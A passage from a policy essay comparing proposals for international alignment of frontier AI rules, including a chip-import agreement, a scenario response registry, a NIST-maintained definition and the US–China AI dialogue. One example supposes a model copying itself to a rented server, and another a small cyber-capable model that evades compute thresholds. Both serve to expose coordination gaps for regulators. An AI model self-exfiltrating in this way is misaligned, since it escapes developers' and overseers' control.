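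To give countries a reason to comply, Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with a certified system of frontier regulation could import the most advanced AI chips. The chip supply chain is unusually concentrated, with many steps depending on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that let its rules diverge would risk losing its supply of chips, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the two calls.

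Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions. Certifying a whole jurisdiction is simpler than approving every company in it separately, but if a country's law misses a new kind of model, the certifier can only ignore the gap or withdraw a certificate on which the country's whole AI industry may depend. It would probably ignore the gap, at least when the country was large. Separate certificates for particular subjects, such as cyber evaluation, would make a proportionate response easier. The certifier would still need an agreed test of what an adequate law covers, because certification can only enforce a common definition that already exists.

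A larger weakness of Belfield's plan is its dependence on compute. He assumes that larger training runs will keep driving progress, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if, for example, algorithms improved a lot. Since late 2024, developers have made large gains by applying reinforcement learning to smaller models. Chip controls could still limit how many copies of a model a company can run, but they would be less useful for finding the next dangerous model.

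### A registry of planned responses

Regulators with different thresholds might cope well enough if each knew what the others would do in an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that existing policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed.

The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and suggest improvements.

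For example, a model might copy itself to a rented server. The developer plans to alert the national institute, the institute plans to spend 48 hours confirming the report, and the cloud provider plans to shut down the server when the institute asks. Each plan is reasonable, but together they leave the model running for two days. The registry could reveal this delay in advance, and the cloud provider could agree to suspend the server while the institute investigates.

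Mengesha cites experimental games in which players must invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay or what would happen if they crossed it, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Institutes that disagree about dangerous capabilities may face a similar problem, with each doubting that the others will act. Sharing their plans would reduce that doubt, even if the institutes never agreed on a numerical threshold.

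The authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act on their own triggers. Mengesha still expects resistance, because a precise trigger takes away a company's freedom to decide later, and preparation costs the company money while most of the benefit goes to others.

A single public authority would run the registry. If each country set up its own, a developer might file one plan in Washington and a different one in Brussels, and officials in each place might see only the plan filed there. The authorities would then need to share at least the scenarios and the main conflicts between plans.

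### A definition maintained by the center at NIST

Maldonado wants the American center to consult the private sector on its capability-based definition of frontier models, and warns that the definitions in different laws may otherwise diverge further. This would be the easiest design to start because it needs no treaty or new organisation.

A definition in federal law would align only the laws that refer to it. California's Department of Technology would have to take account of it, but the legislatures of New York and Illinois could keep their present wording unless Congress overrode it. The European Commission could use the definition as evidence but would have little reason to let an American agency decide which models EU rules cover.

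Maldonado also wants to keep the category small, so the threshold would tend to rise as the best models improve. A regulator that wants to keep covering any model that can help with a serious cyberattack would need a different definition. The center may also lack the resources to keep the definition current, given its small budget and recent change of director, because it would have to test many models, including ones below the present compute thresholds.

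### Chinese proposals and the US–China dialogue

The World Internet Conference report, drafted by a writing group from Chinese institutions, also defines frontier AI by capability and rejects fixed thresholds for training compute. Its definition includes agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models, and whether a system qualifies depends partly on its tools and permissions. A thousand cooperating agents could therefore count as frontier AI even if the law treated their underlying model as ordinary. But the report has no legal force, and because its definition contains no numbers, two regulators could easily apply it differently.

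The report recommends joint evaluations that produce comparable evidence, checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, and regular reassessment of priorities. A year earlier, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) called for a framework centred on the United Nations. It also mentions China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Either would give Chinese experts a say, which they don't have in the International Network.

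The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that would align definitions. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

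According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". InfoCom, a Greek news site, noted that the announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a definition. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, officials might have to argue about whether the channel applied before they could use it.

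According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also ruled out closer technical cooperation because he believed the US was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters. The two countries could still agree on a short list of incidents to report, since neither would have to reveal how its models work.

### A dangerous model below every threshold

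Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue finds a new training method in early 2027. The company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's, to train a general-purpose model that is mediocre at most tasks but as good as any other model at breaking into computers. It starts selling access in the EU and California on 1 March. It has not signed the EU's code of practice or the Paris call.

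No law requires the start-up to notify anyone, and it may not know what its model can do. Inspectors of large data centres could easily miss the training run. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation, about 1,450 chips could finish the run in 100 days, while a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 20,000. An institute that tests some models below the thresholds or an outside researcher might discover the capability, but otherwise the first sign of it could be a successful attack.

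In the EU, the scientific panel could send an alert, and the Commission could evaluate and designate the model. Designation would probably be necessary, because a model that is mediocre at most tasks may not meet the Act's general definition of high-impact capabilities. California has no official who can designate a model. Even if the legislature responded at once, an ordinary law passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. At the pace Epoch measured for the spread of cyber capabilities, other developers could have similar models by then.

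The proposals would help at different points.

| Arrangement | Who might notice | Who would decide | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present EU law | An institute, an outside researcher or the scientific panel | The Commission | The start-up, after designation |
| Present California law | Nobody has this task | The legislature | Nobody until the law changes |
| Call for Control | Evaluators, if states agree on capability thresholds | States, at a meeting | Each government, under its own law |
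| Belfield's agency | Perhaps nobody, since the training run is small | The agency, on whether national rules still qualify | The national regulator |
| Mengesha's registry | Any participant whose plan has a matching trigger | Each participant, in advance | Participants, or they lose their bonds |
| Maldonado's definition | The center at NIST, if it tests small models | The center, at its next update | Developers under laws that use the definition |

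Mengesha's registry makes it clearest who acts, provided someone has anticipated the scenario. For example, a cloud provider could have promised to suspend the start-up's service once two institutes confirmed the result. The Call for Control would bring governments together, but those that lack the power to designate models would still have nothing to enforce.

The scientific panels would later assess whether other developers could copy the new method. If it worked only for this model, regulators could deal with the start-up and keep their thresholds unchanged. If any competent developer could copy it, the thresholds would need to change, and the panels could use a joint assessment to persuade several governments to change them at the same time.

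None of the designs clearly requires a regulator to respond to a foreign institute's finding. Japan's institute could show in April that the model was dangerous, and officials in Brussels and Sacramento could leave the report unread until an attack happened.

### The case against close alignment

Close alignment can spread mistakes. If ten countries use the same test and it misses a new kind of attack, all ten will miss it. The scientific advice already comes from overlapping groups, since Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel. This makes the advice more consistent, but panels that rely on the same people and papers can repeat the same error. To guard against this, institutes could run the common test, so that others can compare their results, and spend part of their time on their own methods, which might find what the common test missed.

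A single body is also a more attractive target for lobbying, because a company that persuades it changes the rules everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the keenest supporters of common standards. Their concern about safety may be sincere, but they would also benefit from standards that suit their own products. Rotating membership, as in Mengesha's panel, makes it harder for a company to build influence. Companies can also influence separate national bodies, and could find ten weak institutes easier to influence than one strong agency, since an institute with few staff may depend on developers for most of what it knows.

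Regulators can learn from differences between laws. New York generally requires incident reports much sooner than California does, so after a few years officials could see whether the shorter deadline produced earlier warnings or just worse reports. But the comparison works only if both states count the same events as incidents. Common definitions and measurements therefore make experiments with different duties more useful, which is a reason to align expert bodies more closely than laws.

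Influence over a common standard would be very unequal. Governments with frontier developers have better access to models and more experts, so other countries may end up applying rules that suit another country's industry. The Call for Control asks for countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. This would help more than a formal vote alone, because a country that can't test a model has to rely on another country's findings.

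The US government's AI Action Plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations but criticises many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" or coming under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer. An agreement limited to test methods and incident reports would partly meet this objection, because Washington could still decide what duties follow from a result. It would not reassure officials who regard the test methods themselves as an American advantage.
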